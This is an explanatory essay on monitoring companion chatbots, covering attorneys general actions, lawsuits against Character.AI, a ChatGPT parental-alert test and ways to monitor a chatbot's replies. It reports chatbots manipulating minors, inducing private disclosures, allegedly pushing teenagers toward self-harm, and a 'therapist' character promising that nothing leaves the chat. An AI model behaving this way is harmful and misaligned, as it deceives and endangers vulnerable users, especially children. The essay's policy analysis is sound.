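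The Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) announced a letter demanding that major AI companies add safeguards to their chatbots. California Insider reported that attorneys general also recommended that companies "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety". Kentucky has gone further and sued Character Technologies. According to Mondaq's summary, the state's complaint alleges that the product manipulates minors and induces users to reveal their most private thoughts and emotions.

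Separation could mean that the systems choosing notifications, prices and replies have no access to attachment scores. An auditor could test this by creating pairs of accounts that differ only in how attached the simulated user seems. If the more attached account received more notifications or subscription offers, the company would have to explain the difference. In Europe, the GDPR also limits companies from reusing data collected for safety in their marketing.

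### People harmed without a monitor

The risks of monitoring must be weighed against the harm that happens without it. Character.AI kept its users' chat histories, so a user could be harmed by a conversation and still have no privacy. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the company settled several lawsuits accusing it of pushing teenagers to self-harm and suicide. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after a breakdown closely tied to a romantic and sexual relationship with a Character.AI character.

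Users may also confide in a chatbot because it promises secrecy. In a test by consumer groups, a Character.AI "therapist" wrote, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes this from a court filing by the states. A monitor that read only the model's replies could flag such a promise without storing anything the user said.

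The case for monitoring is strongest for minors. In a letter reported by PPC Land, attorneys general told AI companies that their access to data about users' interactions made them the "most immediate line of defense" for children. Federal law requires a company to get a parent's verified consent before it shares the personal data of a child under 13. California requires extra protections when an operator knows a user is a minor, including break reminders every three hours and measures against sexual content.

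Parents' interest in knowing can conflict with a teenager's interest in privacy. ChatGPT's alerts for parents are meant to respect both. Automated systems look for signs that a teenager might hurt themselves, and a small team of reviewers decides whether to contact the parent, who gets a warning but not the conversation. In *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, Brinsa describes an October 2026 test of this system by the Center for Countering Digital Harm. Researchers posing as 13-year-olds asked about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drugs on four accounts linked to parents. Two of the parent accounts received an alert within 15 minutes of the researchers' first questions about suicide and self-harm. The other two received none, and none of the four received one about eating disorders.

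Four accounts are too few to measure how often the alerts fail, and the system monitors for danger to the teenager rather than manipulation by the chatbot. Still, the test suggests that a real family could give up some privacy and get no warning.

Extra protection for minors can require more surveillance, because an operator may have to guess users' ages from what they write. An operator doesn't need to identify children to run a monitor that checks the chatbot's replies on every account and blocks the worst ones without saving a score.
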